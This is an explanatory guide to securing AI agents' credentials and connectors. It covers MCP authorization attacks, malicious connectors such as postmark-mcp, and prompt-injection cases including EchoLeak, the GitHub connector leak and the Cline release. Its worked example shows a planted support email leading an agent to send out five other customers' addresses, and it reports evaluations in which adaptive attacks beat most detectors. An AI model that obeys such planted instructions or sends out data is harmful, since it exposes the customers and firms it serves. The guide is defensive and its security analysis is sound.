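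An agent can connect to several services and have very little access to each, though Auth0 measures access by the number of services. The support agent needs the inbox, the database and the carrier, but it doesn't need 40,000 records to answer one customer. Auth0 also recommends limiting access this way, with permissions that change from task to task, so it is objecting to blunt restrictions such as making an agent read-only or requiring approval for every sensitive action.

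Approving every request would take a lot of staff time. If the support agent makes three requests for each of 300 messages a day, staff would have 900 requests to review. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, and at that pace the reviews would take two hours a day. Under the policy above, if one message in twenty comes from an address that doesn't match, staff would face about 15 prompts a day, which would take two minutes at the same pace. They would then have time to read each prompt properly.

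The coding assistant is a harder case, because its developer can't list the commands it will need next week. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is meant to handle such work without constant approval prompts. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In the same test, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

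Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At the firm, that means keeping the live web shop's credentials away from the coding assistant. The assistant could work freely on a copy of the shop with invented customer data, and the developer would approve each release to the live shop.

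## Connecting an agent to a third-party application

The kitchen equipment firm writes the policy for its own gateway, but connecting the support agent to an outside application also makes the firm depend on software that other companies control. Suppose customers start asking the agent to arrange returns. An outside returns service can print the labels and issue refunds, but it has no MCP connector of its own, so the firm considers one run by an integration company. The agent's software would call the connector, which would call the returns service, and each connection would need its own authorization.

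### How MCP authorization works

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, describes how an agent's software gets access to a connector it has never used before. That version was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. For the returns connector, the sequence would be:

1. The agent's software sends the connector a request without a token. The connector refuses it and gives the address of a document that explains how to get access. If the refusal contains no address, the software looks for the document in standard locations.
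2. The document lists the authorization servers whose tokens the connector accepts. The software picks one and fetches that server's description of itself, which includes the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens.
3. The software identifies itself to the authorization server.
4. The software generates a random secret and opens the server's sign-in page in Marta's browser. Its request includes a hash of the secret (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret), the scopes it wants and the connector's address.
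5. Marta signs in and consents. The server returns an authorization code and should include its own name. If it does, the software checks that name against the one it recorded in step 2.
6. The software exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, and gives the connector's address again.
7. The software sends the token with every request. Each time, the connector checks that the token is valid and that the server issued it for this connector.

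The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret. The name check in step 5 is for a different attack, in which a malicious authorization server gets the software to send it a code that an honest server issued. PKCE can't prevent this because the software would send the secret along with the code. Since July 2026, the agent's software has had to make this check, but only when the server includes its name. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the software proceeds without the check.

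Steps 1 and 2 also carry a risk, because the agent's software sends requests to addresses that an unfamiliar connector supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious connector could supply an address inside the firm's network, such as the one where a rented server gets its cloud credentials. The software should refuse private addresses, including any it is redirected to.

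The connector also influences which scopes Marta sees. If its refusal in step 1 names the scopes that the request needs, the agent's software requests those. Otherwise, the software requests every scope listed in the connector's document. That list should be minimal, but if the integration company includes every scope it supports, Marta's consent page will show them all.

If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the connector can report the missing scope, and the software can ask Marta for a new token. The new request also includes the old scopes, so the agent's permissions tend to grow. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have requested it. Marta therefore needs to know which task prompted the request.

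### Tying a token to one connector

The connector's address goes in a field called `resource`, which a standard called Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 (RFC 8707) defines:

```text
resource=https://returns-connector.example
```

The authorization server records this address in the token, normally in the "aud" claim, and the connector must reject any token that isn't meant for it. Suppose one authorization server issues tokens for ten of the firm's connectors, and one is malicious. Without this check, the malicious connector could take the token it receives from the agent and try it at the other nine. Dissanayaka, of the identity software company WSO2, calls this kind of reuse the most common exploit in production.

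The protection depends on the agent's software, the connector, and the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the agent's software to send the field and the connector to check the resulting token, but acknowledges that some authorization servers don't support the field. Such a server may issue a token without the restriction. A correctly restricted token is still a bearer token unless the server has tied it to a key, and anyone who steals a bearer token issued for the returns connector can use it there.

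### Passing the token on to the application

The connector needs some credential for the returns service. The easiest design is to forward whatever token the agent's software sent, but MCP forbids this practice, known as token pass-through. It goes wrong as follows:

1. The agent's software obtains a token that the returns service accepts and sends it to the connector.
2. The connector doesn't check for whom the server issued the token, and forwards it unchanged.
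3. The returns service finds the token valid and carries out the request.
4. A thief steals another returns-service token from an unrelated program and sends it to the connector, which forwards his requests too.

The connector can't reliably tell its callers apart, and the returns service's log may attribute their requests to the wrong program. Anyone holding the token can also easily get around any limit the connector enforces, such as 20 printed labels a day, by going directly to the returns service.

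To fix this, the connector must accept only tokens issued for itself and use a separate token at the returns service. It can get the second token by sending Marta to the returns service to consent, or through token exchange if the returns service supports it. Someone with only the first token can then reach the returns service only through the connector.

Some connectors have been slow to drop pass-through. Nextcloud MCP server's *ADR-005*, a design record for a connector to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes pass-through as the default mode and proposes replacing it with token exchange. The developer peteski22 (2025) found a different shortcut in the official connectors he examined for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. Each took a fixed key at start-up, so everyone who used the same running copy also shared its identity. He blamed the standard, which banned pass-through but, in the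 version then current, did not specify how a connector should authenticate to the application behind it.

A fixed key can comply with MCP's rules. The MCP authorization sequence is for connectors reached over a network. A connector that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the agent's software is supposed to take its credentials from the computer's environment, which often means a key in a configuration file.

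### Letting anyone register a client

Before the authorization server sends out a code, it has to know which software is asking and where to return the code. In March 2025, MCP adopted Dynamic Client Registration, which lets software register itself by submitting a name and a return address. This is convenient when an agent meets a connector for the first time, but if the server accepts anyone, an attacker can exploit it:

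1. He registers a program under a familiar name, with a return address that he controls.
2. He sends Marta a link to the authorization server's genuine sign-in page.
3. She recognises the site and the program's name, signs in and consents.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can use the connector as Marta.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the exchange and knows the secret. The most useful warning would be the return address on the consent page, but many servers don't show it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 connectors that allowed this kind of registration and found that 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous program and 72 failed to show the address to the user. These rates don't apply to connectors in general,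 because the study covered only connectors with open registration and had to leave out 316 that companies had placed behind strict access controls.

The recommended replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, which the software's developer publishes at a web address. The document lists the software's name and permitted return addresses, and its web address serves as the software's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check the return address in each request against that document. An attacker can publish his own document, but he needs a web domain to do so, and the server can limit which domains it accepts.

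This doesn't reliably identify software on a laptop, because such software often receives its code at "localhost", an address that means "this computer". A malicious program already on Marta's laptop could present the genuine software's document and collect the code itself. The server should warn her when a code will go to a local address.

Open registration will remain in use for some time because Model Context Protocol (2026), which deprecated it in July, allows at least 12 months before removing a deprecated feature. The firm can avoid the problem for its own agent by registering it with the integration company in advance, which is the standard's preferred method when available. The integration company still has to restrict other registrations, because an attacker can use an unrestricted registration to target Marta.

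### Reusing one program's consent for another

Marta saw a consent page in the registration attack, but an attacker can sometimes avoid showing one if the connector passes users on to another company's login. For this to work, the connector must accept open registrations, use the same identifier at the returns service for all its callers, and not ask users for consent itself. The returns service must also remember earlier consent with a cookie, a small record in the user's browser.

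1. Marta approves the connector at the returns service, which stores the cookie so that it doesn't have to ask her again.
2. An attacker registers his own program with the connector and sends Marta a link.
3. She clicks it, and her browser presents the cookie to the returns service. The returns service can tell only that the connector is asking, which she has already approved, so it skips the consent page.
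4. The returns service sends a code to the connector. The connector then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's program.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the returns service through the connector, as Marta.

The connector is another confused deputy, because it uses Marta's approval on behalf of a program she never approved. Tying the token to the connector doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacker obtains a token issued for that connector.

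The connector must show Marta its own consent page for each new program before it sends her to the returns service. The page must name the program, list the permissions requested at the returns service and show where the code will go. The connector must record her approval for that program alone. It must not set the cookie that tracks the login until she has approved, or a crafted link could skip this page too.

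Of the 119 connectors that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 sent users to another company's login. Seven of these put the final return address in a field that an attacker could edit without the connector detecting the change.

### How many public connectors require a login

The first version of MCP, published in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote connectors. Zhou and colleagues explain that MCP began as a way to connect software on one computer. The protocol added the OAuth framework in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). In June, it made the `resource` field compulsory for the agent's software (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and in November metadata documents became a recommended way to register. Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version, so a connector that lets anyone in can comply with the standard.

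Zhou and colleagues have the best measurement of what connectors do. They searched for signs of MCP using FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index computers reachable from the internet, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP exchange and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not a connector.

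| What the connector requires | Connectors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The share of connectors without authentication overstates the amount of data at risk. The researchers looked at a random selection of the open connectors and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who could connect to it query more than 5,000 internal records in a company's customer management system, including customers' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the connector for internal use and had mistakenly left out authentication. The kitchen equipment firm could make the same mistake if its web developer built a connector to the customer database and put it on a public server for testing.

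The figures also count servers, not companies. When the researchers prepared a smaller group of 1,118 for detailed testing, they discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one service. If duplicates are as common in the whole sample, a few operators with many copies could have shifted the percentages considerably. The sample also excludes connectors inside private networks.

A second study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), drew on eleven sources, including package directories and certificate records, and confirmed about 640 live connectors in July 2026. It audited 414 of them and reports authentication deficiencies in 380, or 92%, a higher figure than the first study's but for a different measure. The category seems to include more than missing logins, because the study separately counts connectors that require no credential. It also cites a May estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related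 addresses worldwide, so each study probably covered only a minority of them.

### When the connector itself is malicious

A connector can carry out every authorization step correctly and still misuse the data it receives. Its publisher writes the descriptions of what each tool does and what information the agent should supply. In the description of a label-printing tool, the publisher could tell the agent to include the customer's full order history. The integration company would then receive that history, even though the returns service doesn't need it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it in 5.5% of 1,899 connectors.

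A publisher can also wait until customers have approved a harmless tool and then change it. *MCP Security Best Practices*, a guide for people who build and use connectors, recommends reading the descriptions before trusting a connector, locking its version and comparing its tool definitions after each update. The firm can't lock the version of a connector that runs on the integration company's servers, but its gateway can store a fingerprint of each approved tool's name, description and inputs, and block the tool if any of them changes. MCP lets a connector announce changes to its tools, but a malicious publisher has no reason to use this feature.

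A fingerprint of the description won't detect a change in the code behind it. For example, the postmark-mcp package was a connector that let AI agents send mail through the email delivery service Postmark. According to Koi Security, which discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

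The developer had no connection with Postmark. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that he copied the genuine code that Postmark maintained on GitHub, added his line and published the result under the same name on npm, a public directory of software packages. He uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it was downloaded 1,643 times before he deleted it. OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

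Koi Security, which sells software that detects malicious packages, estimated that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have been exposed. It based this on download counts, which include automated downloads and packages that nobody ran, so the true number could be much lower. The added line itself isn't in doubt, since the public database confirms both that emails were secretly copied and the version in which the copying began.

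None of the authorization steps would have stopped the postmark-mcp connector from adding an extra recipient to its users' emails. The connector had permission to send mail, and it sent the messages that its users' agents asked for. A gateway that allowed replies only to the customer's own address wouldn't have stopped it either, because the connector added the recipient after the gateway had approved the message. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) told users to check the mail provider's log, which would have shown the extra recipient. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

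### Checks before connecting

Most of these problems are easier to find before the agent has live access. The firm can check the returns connector in this order:

1. Identify the publisher. The safest route to a connector is a link on the application's own website, not a search by name in a package directory. Anyone searching npm for Postmark's connector could have found the impostor's. Since the returns service doesn't publish a connector, the firm should ask whether it knows and approves of the integration company. If the connector runs on a staff computer, the installer should also show the exact command it will run, because that command has the same access to the computer as the agent's software.

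2. Compare the requested scopes with the task. The agent needs to create labels and look up returns. If the consent page also asks for permission to issue refunds, the firm should request a narrower set or look for another connector. There may be two consent pages, one for the connector and one for the returns service, and the second determines what the integration company can reach.

3. Find out where the tokens are stored. A connector on a staff computer may keep a fixed key in a configuration file. A hosted one keeps its customers' tokens on its own servers, as Drift did before thieves stole them. The firm should ask how the integration company encrypts the tokens, which of its staff and programs can read them, and whether any end up in its logs.

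4. Fix the version. For a package, this means installing one exact version and reviewing the changes before moving to the next. Automatic updates would have brought version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp to everyone who had been using 1.0.15. A fixed version also misses security repairs, so someone has to watch for new releases. For a hosted connector, the closest substitute is the fingerprint of its tool definitions.

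5. Establish what the vendor can do with the grant. The integration company has its own token for the returns service and can use it while the support agent is switched off. Those requests don't go through the firm's gateway, so the firm's policy doesn't limit them. Only the token's scopes and the returns service's own rules do. The contract should cover what the integration company may copy, how long it may keep it and which subcontractors can see it.

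6. Test how to withdraw access. There are two grants to cancel, the agent's access to the connector and the connector's access to the returns service. Removing the connector from the agent's settings may leave the second in place, so the integration company could still reach the firm's returns. The firm can connect a test account, cancel both grants, and ask the integration company to try the old connection. If the connector relies on a fixed key, the firm needs to know who can replace that key and what else will stop working.

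## Limiting what injected instructions can make the account do

Even a well-chosen connector with a locked version carries out whatever the agent requests, and anything the agent reads can affect those requests. The support agent reads messages from anyone who knows the firm's email address. The firm should assume that planted instructions will sometimes work, and limit what they can make the account do.

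### Why the model can't separate instructions from data

Before the model chooses an action, the agent's software combines the firm's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message into one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also just part of the input. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but a sentence in the customer's message can still change what the model does next.

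Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker typed part of a database command into a web form, and the website pasted it into a command of its own. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command first and then insert the visitor's text where the database can only treat it as a value. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that this remedy doesn't carry over because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates code from data. They cite measurements in which current models failed to separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and neither careful prompting nor further training reliably changed that.

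A strict separation would also make the agent less useful. A customer who writes "please send it to my sister instead" is giving an instruction that the firm may well want the agent to follow. Whether the agent should follow it depends on whether she has the authority to ask for it, which the agent often can't tell from her message alone.

Many coding agents look for instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, where developers explain how to work on a project. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that a security company, Forever Security, found such a file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. It contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens. The company says it intervened before any real damage. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser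 download it. Its researchers reproduced the attack on two popular coding agents. Both agents followed the file as designed, so the vendors have no bug to patch.

### One message and five other customers

Suppose the support agent still has its original set-up, without the gateway and its policy. An attack could then run as follows.

1. Someone writes to the support inbox about a late parcel. Further down, the message describes what looks like a routine complaints procedure, which calls for the details of the last five customers who bought the same dish.
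2. The agent's software adds the message to the model's input. The model takes the procedure to be part of its job and asks for a search.
3. The connector attaches the agent's token. The database finds the token valid and the search within its scope, and returns five records.
4. The records join the same input. The model writes a helpful answer about the parcel and includes five names and home addresses.
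5. The mail connector sends the reply with the agent's own mail token, which permits sending.

The attacker never held a credential, and both applications gave the agent only what it was entitled to. The firm could have used a detector to screen the message when it arrived, or a model trained to resist injected instructions when deciding what to do. It could also have used a design that limits the consequences by restricting the agent's requests for records and the reply it sent.

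### EchoLeak and the GitHub connector

Researchers have demonstrated the same sequence against widely used products. One is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs got data out of Copilot by sending one email. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

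The email's instructions were worded as if for its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's detector for planted instructions let it through. The email also covered many everyday topics, such as leave and onboarding, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it when an employee asked about one of them. The instructions then led Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image.

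Two further safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The page loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the researchers' server. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, without a click.

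According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Ravia's team sold protection against such attacks, but Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and fixed it. The fix closed the routes that the researchers had found, but it couldn't train the model to refuse when an outsider's email directs a search through internal files. Ravia regards this weakness as the root of the problem.

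In May 2025, Invariant Labs, another security company, demonstrated a simpler leak through GitHub's own MCP connector, using code repositories it had set up for the test. A developer had connected an agent with a token that covered both public and private repositories. An attacker planted instructions in an issue, a public problem report, in the public repository. When the developer asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted instructions, opened the private repositories, and copied some of their contents into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read them.

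The connector had no faulty code, but a token limited to the public repository would have made the attack fail even if the text had completely misled the model. But Ravia says no setting available to an administrator would have stopped EchoLeak.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Most of the largest AI security incidents of 2026 had causes other than injected instructions. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a third-quarter roundup by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The roundup's main cases are agents that broke out of evaluations and malware that spread itself through software packages. Among incidents linked to injected instructions, the most serious with confirmed consequences is probably the one at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations.

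adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, the researcher who discovered the weakness, gives its history. On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers added an AI agent to sort the issues that people opened on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could also run commands on the machine it used. In his own copy of the project, adnanthekhan found that a suitable title made the agent install software of his choosing every time he tried.

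The sorting agent had little access of its own, so its reach R₀ was modest. But it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test version, so an attacker who altered those files could take over the nightly job and steal its publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for the public version, so R₁ included the ability to send software to millions of developers.

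He reported this on 1 January 2026, got no answer from the developers in five weeks, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent that day, but when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an agent with full access to the user's computer. In *Post-mortem*, written for Cline, Rizwan (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours and says that the release delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. But the developers who received it hadn't agreed to install another agent.

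LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a report of about 4,000 downloads. Some of those may have been automated, so the number of affected machines could be lower than the headline's 4,000. The role of prompt injection is also less certain than the theft. adnanthekhan found signs that the shared files were tampered with between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but does not claim proof. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the attack to a particular issue whose title copied adnanthekhan's published test.

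Cline could have prevented the theft without a more resistant model. An agent that sorts issues only needs to read them and apply labels. If it hadn't been able to run commands, or if the publishing job hadn't used files that the agent could alter, the attacker would have gained very little from the planted title.

### Trained resistance and detectors

AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions. This lowers the success rate of attacks but can't guarantee what a model will do with a particular message. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's own assessment that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which more training on attacks left agents easier to hijack.

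Agents do not always stop when they recognise an attack. Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that in the company's own tests, models were nearly perfect at recognising phishing but often carried on with the task anyway. In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers said one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in something it read. The survey relies on what developers remember, and 1Password sells controls on agents' credentials.

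A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that examines text before the agent reads it or checks what the agent is about to do. It helps only if it catches an injected instruction before the agent carries it out. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes researchers' test of Manus, an agent that people connect to their email. Manus caught an ordinary planted instruction. When the researchers disguised the instruction in an unusual encoding, Manus decoded it, ran the code and only then warned its owner. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

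*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of both approaches. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, whereas developers usually test against a fixed list of known attacks. Their software tried a text, then used the defended system's response to improve the next attempt. Ten of the twelve defences they tested are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own rules.

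| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
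| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised prompt | 96% to 98% |
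| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |

These defenses did much better on the usual tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. MetaSecAlign's reported rate on the same benchmark was 2%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

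These rates are not the odds that one email will succeed, because the researchers could revise their text many times, had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, could see the detector's score for each version. Someone writing to the support inbox sees only the replies, but if a detector's maker has published it, he can practise on his own copy and send only the version that worked. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than the others.

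Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A detector would reduce the number of planted messages the firm's support agent reads, and its alerts could reveal attempted attacks. But the firm shouldn't treat the detector as a reason to give the agent wider access.

### How to read a test score

Suppose a supplier reports that only 1% of attacks succeed against its agent. If an attacker makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

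P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injected message independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone can send the support inbox 100 messages in an afternoon at almost no cost. With a model ten times as resistant, the chance would reach about 63% after 1,000 messages.

An agent that resists all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate would resist 300 independent attacks about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent attacks succeeds, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

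Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect another. Real attacks often break these assumptions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often its adaptive attacks succeeded in coding tasks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model, released in November 2025. Narisetty and colleagues report the results, which can be compared with the formula's predictions based on the first result.

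| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half the tasks in a test and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a random task is 43%, instead of the 63% it would be if every task had a 1% rate. For a firm whose agent does one of the vulnerable tasks, the chance is 87%. Newer models than Opus 4.5 may do better, but a supplier should still report how the rate grows with repeated attempts.

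A test can also look more reassuring than it is when its trials aren't independent. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times. If 300 trials consist of 30 attacks with ten near-copies of each, and the copies always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials. Even if every attack were resisted, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. An attacker whose attempts improve as he learns from each failure will also do better than the formula predicts.

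A buyer looking at test results for a defence should ask who designed the attacks, whether they knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they had for each task, and what counted as a success. An agent that starts to follow a planted instruction but can't complete it may count as a failure in one test and a success in another. The results should also include how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, since an agent that refuses every task will resist every attack.

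### The Agents Rule of Two

A firm can avoid relying on such scores if a successful injection has no way to do serious harm. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simple version of this idea. It names three properties, and says that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session:

- it processes text that outsiders may have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
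- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles what Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the "lethal trifecta". The trifecta consists of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, the same properties used earlier to rank the firm's accounts. Meta's third property is broader because it includes making changes as well as sending data out. The sales chatbot can't send anything out, so it lacks the full trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties because it reads customers' delivery notes and can both read and alter their records. A planted note could therefore make it change another customer's delivery address.

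The support agent has all three as well, and the firm could remove any one of them:

| What the firm removes | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text | A web form with fixed choices replaces the free message | Customers can't explain unusual problems |
| Private data | The agent can't open the customer database | It can answer only general questions |
| Changes and outside messages | The agent writes drafts, and staff send them | Someone has to read about 300 drafts a day |

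The third option also relies on tired people to notice an address that doesn't belong in a reply. It may be better to split the work between two agents, one that reads messages but has no access to the database, and another that uses the database but doesn't see the messages. This works only if they exchange narrow data, such as an order number, because a free-text summary from the first agent can contain planted instructions.

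It is hard to stop an account from sending data out, because any action that an outsider can observe may reveal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how researchers at the security company Radware first got data out of ChatGPT by having it add the data to a web address. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it opened. A Radware researcher responded by supplying a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025. Because other methods may remain, a rule that lists permitted destinations is safer than one that lists forbidden methods.

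Lists of forbidden commands can often be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

An agent with only two of Meta's properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' messages and can send mail, but has no access to private data, could send fraudulent offers in the firm's name. The rule also ignores how much private data an agent can access, which matters greatly for the support agent because a message could open one record or 40,000.

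### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies finer limits. CaMeL combines two older ideas, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design. One is Willison's "dual LLM pattern" of 2023, which uses one model to plan the work and another to read untrusted text. The other is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data with where it came from and where it may go.

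The planning model receives only a trusted request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody types a request when the support agent answers its inbox, so the firm's own description of the task would have to serve. A simplified plan for parcel questions might look like this:

```python
message = next_message()
record  = find_customer(message.sender)
order   = reader(message.text, "Which order is this about?", OrderNumber)
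parcel  = ask_carrier(record.orders[order].tracking)
send_mail(to=message.sender, body=status_letter(order, parcel))
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan line by line, and only the interpreter can use the tools. On the third line, it calls the reading model, which sees the customer's text but has no tools. The reading model must return an order number, which the interpreter stores with a label.

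If the message contains the false complaints procedure, the reading model may treat it as genuine, but the plan has no step that searches for five other customers. The reading model can at most return a wrong order number. The fourth line fails if that order isn't in the sender's record; otherwise, the customer receives news of the wrong one of her own parcels.

Fixing the plan doesn't prevent every leak. Some customers write from a different address, so the firm may want a plan that looks them up by the name in the message:

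```python
name   = reader(message.text, "Whose order is this about?", Name)
record = find_customer(name)
```

A stranger can now choose the record by giving another customer's name, without changing the plan. Separating the two models would not stop the agent from sending that customer's details to the stranger. To help prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter gives each value a "capability", which here means a label listing the value's source and permitted recipients.

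| Value | Source | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the message | Reading model, from the stranger's text | Staff, the stranger, the database |
| Record 27511 | Customer database | Staff, customer 27511 |
| Tracking number | Record 27511 | Staff, customer 27511, the carrier |
| Reply | The message, the record and the carrier's answer | Staff |

The reply inherits the limits on everything that went into it, so it may go only to staff, the only people allowed to receive every part. When the plan tries to send it to the stranger, the interpreter blocks it because he isn't a permitted recipient. The firm's gateway policy lacked this rule and allowed any reply to the sender, whatever it contained. The rule also blocks the reply to a husband asking about his wife's order, so a member of staff has to deal with him.

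The guarantee also covers only actions and destinations. If the reading model wrote the body of the reply, a stranger could get the firm's agent to promise him a refund in writing. The plan above avoids this by filling in a standard letter. Some jobs can't be planned in advance, such as "follow the instructions in this supplier's email".

### What CaMeL costs, and where it leaks

Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, CaMeL using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so running the model would cost nearly three times as much. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also calls the loss of usefulness modest for the security gained over Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and filtering the agent's tools.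 *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing system, found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences.

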